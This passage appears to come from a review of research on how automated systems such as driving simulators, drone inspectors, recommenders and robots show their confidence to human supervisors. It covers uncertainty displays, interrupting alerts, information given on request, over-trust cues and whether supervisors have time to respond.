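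In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the takeover, drivers with the display increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by 22 percentage points and looked less at the tablet. Drivers without the display could see the same fog but didn't significantly change how they divided their attention. The display group's trust ratings fell as the fog thickened, while the other drivers' ratings did not vary with visibility.

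Despite these benefits, drivers with the display spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover. They also rated the task as requiring more effort and solved fewer search problems, even when the car's uncertainty was at its lowest. Several of these drawbacks arise because drivers have to look at the display to find out whether it has changed.

The timing of the failure also favoured the display. The heartbeat was at its maximum for the 40 seconds before the only failure in the drive. On real roads, a car could reach high uncertainty many times without needing help, and drivers might learn to ignore the display. Fog was the only cause of uncertainty, and every participant experienced it in the same order.

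### Interrupting the driver

Gerber and colleagues tested whether an uncertainty display works when drivers have something more enjoyable to watch. In a simulator, 215 people watched entertaining videos on a head-up display, which projects an image into the driver's view of the road. One group saw only the video. For a second group, bars beside the video grew and changed from green to red as the car's uncertainty rose. A third group had no bars, but when uncertainty was high, a message to check the environment replaced the picture while the sound continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the message.

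Interruptions led people to alternate between the video and the road for a while, especially when the bars had warned them in advance. Without interruptions, the bars worsened monitoring compared with the video alone. Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), a summary from a company whose employees co-wrote the study, concludes that such a display may reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the situation. It also notes that the display has not yet been shown to improve takeovers. The experiment's main evidence is about where people looked, not whether they then acted safely.

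The result for bars alone conflicts with the benefits that Kunze and colleagues found, possibly because their display flashed at each increase and their participants had a search task instead of a film. People may also have treated green bars as permission to stop watching the road. Helldin's drivers, too, looked away for longer when they had bars. Looking away can be a sensible use of a forecast, but it leaves nobody watching if the car fails to recognise a hazard.

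An interruption is a forceful alert, and its usefulness depends on the quality of the confidence estimate that triggers it. A drop in confidence would have been a poor trigger for the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied.

### Letting supervisors ask

Showing information only on request avoids constant monitoring and interruptions. It could also improve decisions, because people may read it more carefully if they chose to see it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with the vehicle-choice task from their earlier work. The Recommender was right in 80% of missions. Participants completed 50 missions with a simple display and 50 with a fuller one, which showed how the Recommender had calculated its figures and what it projected. In another 50, they chose which display to use.

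| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions in which they chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Participants who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Having the choice did not make people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice in either experiment. In the first, they accepted 91% of correct recommendations when they could choose, 92% when they always had the fuller display and 88% when they always had the simple one. However, they were also more inclined to agree with the Recommender under the first two arrangements than under the third, and they did not reject more of its wrong advice.

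In the first experiment, higher stakes did not make participants significantly more likely to ask for information. Mistakes on high-risk missions reduced their bonuses by more, but they chose the fuller display on 40% of those missions and 37% of low-risk ones. They did choose it more often for missions they considered difficult. Their average difficulty rating was 5.5 out of 10 when they chose the fuller display and 3.9 when they didn't.

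The first experiment was a weak test because the fuller display did not improve accuracy. Participants had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and the two fixed displays alternated unpredictably. Tatasciore and colleagues removed both features in the second experiment, and the choice still gave no measurable advantage. When they pooled six of their experiments, always showing the fuller display improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad and sped up correct decisions. The improvement came from accepting more correct advice; people did not reliably reject more wrong advice.

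These experiments tested separate decisions that each took up to half a minute, so they provide only indirect evidence about forecasts that change during a task. Participants could also see the hazards and weightings that made a mission difficult, but a dispatcher whose truck runs into trouble out of sight has no such prompt to request an update.

### Cues for people who rely too much

The fourth policy responds to the supervisor's behaviour as well as the system's confidence. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) defines over-trust using three probabilities: the machine's chance of success (P_auto), the person's own chance of success (P_man) and the person's estimate of the machine's chance (P_trust). Over-trust occurs when the person thinks the machine would do better than they would, but P_man is higher than P_auto. Under-trust is the reverse.

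P_trust is hard to measure, so the method infers it from choices. If someone hands the task to the machine when P_man is higher than P_auto, the software flags that choice. It shows a cue only if it also flagged at least one of the person's two previous choices, so a single flagged choice does not trigger one.

Okamura and Yamada tested this with an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint on a road, participants either let the drone look for potholes or inspected a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a storm reduced this to 50%. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. Four groups also received a cue when the software detected over-trust, and a fifth group received none.

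| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes on the drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The group without cues did not significantly change its behaviour, despite the thunder, the darkened screen and the falling reliability indicator. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more photographs themselves during the storm. The written warning that a choice might not be a good idea worked best, perhaps because it referred to the decision people had just made.

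Accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups, but the sample was probably too small to detect a useful gain. Manual inspections during the storm were about 86% accurate. If people inspected 22% of the photographs at that accuracy and left the rest to a drone that was right half the time, they would get 58% right, close to the observed 60%. If they inspected 63%, they would get 73% right, close to the observed 72%. A measure of how well people distinguished damaged from undamaged road did improve significantly with the written warning.

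The experiment doesn't show that detecting over-trust was necessary. No group received the written warning at fixed times or whenever the drone became unreliable, and either approach might have worked just as well. The analysis also left out 78 of the 194 participants, who flew off course and did not complete enough inspections.

The method depends on knowing whether the person would do better than the machine. Okamura and Yamada controlled the drone's reliability and designed the photographs to be easy enough for people, but a real system would have to estimate both probabilities. The method can also misclassify a sensible choice as over-trust, because it ignores the time that manual inspection takes. By the researchers' estimates, each manual inspection took five seconds longer than an automatic one, and anyone who inspected all 22 required checkpoints by hand would have run out of time.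 They suggest multiplying P_man by a factor to account for such costs. They did not test cues for under-trust.

Newer methods try to predict how a person will respond. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes Pred-RC, which estimates how likely someone is to rely on a machine with and without a cue. It shows the cue only when doing so should move the person towards the right choice, so it needs fewer cues.

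Warmsley and colleagues built an image classifier that requests help when its confidence is low. They compared two versions with the same 80% accuracy, one of which had learned to recognise its own errors better. Participants trusted that version about 40% more, and team performance was about 5% higher. Only eight people took part in each of the two rounds. Both versions adapted their requests to the person, so the comparison is evidence that better self-assessment helps, but not that adaptation does.

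The adaptive rule in the first round could even make over-reliance worse. The classifier initially requested help when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by 5 points each time a person ignored a request and rose by 5 each time a person stepped in without one. Someone who wrongly ignored requests would therefore receive fewer of them.

### Whether there is time to act

A warning can be correct and still come too late. The supervisor has to notice it, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out while it can still help.

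Suppose the gang has blocked the truck's road, and a dispatcher needs 70 seconds to respond to an alert: 10 to notice it, 35 to find the problem on the map, 10 to choose another route and 15 to send it. If an alert sounds when the success probability falls below 0.7, and that happens 60 seconds before the last turn-off, it comes too late. An alert set at 0.8 might sound 90 seconds before the turn-off, but it would also sound on runs where the forecast dips and then recovers. If 20 runs in every 100 drop below 0.8 and only 5 of them need help, 15 of the 20 alerts are false alarms.

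The same problem helps to explain Kunze and colleagues' results. At 70 miles an hour, the takeover request came seven seconds, or about 220 metres, before the stopped vehicle. Both groups touched the controls after a little over two seconds, which left less than five seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers with the heartbeat display had already received 40 seconds of strong warning, and many had used that time to look at the road. The early warning seems to have helped them understand the traffic before they had to react.

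After an alert directs supervisors' attention to a situation, they still need time to assess it. In *Are you in the loop*, Louw and Merat found that drivers' gaze became similar after an uncertainty alert, whether they had previously been doing a visual task or trying to see through simulated fog. But even when two drivers look at the same car, only one may have had time to judge its speed.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a virtual-reality cockpit in which software flies a dogfight and the pilot can take over. The display includes an estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The software reassesses the fight several times a second, so designers must slow the updates to a speed that people can follow. The display also shows whether the pilot is attacking or defending, and some pilots wanted this indicator to appear only when they were defending.

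Slower updates are easier to read but delay bad news. Suppose the truck's true chance of success drops suddenly from 0.85 to 0.40, and each second its display closes 10% of the remaining gap between the displayed figure and the true one. The displayed figure takes four seconds to fall below 0.7. That delay hardly matters to a dispatcher who has several minutes to respond, but it would use more than half the time available in a seven-second takeover request.

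Sensor range also limits how much warning a supervisor can get, however the forecast is displayed. Conlon and colleagues' robot could detect obstacles up to ten grid squares away, so it could revise its forecast before it reached them. If the robot moved one square a minute, its supervisor would have up to ten minutes to respond, but at ten squares a second, the supervisor would have at most one second.

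A system that asks for help therefore needs a plan for when no one answers. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) requires developers to specify when the robot asks for help and what happens if the person does not respond. The truck, for example, could turn into a guarded yard and wait. The order would be late, but the dispatcher would have time to study the map.
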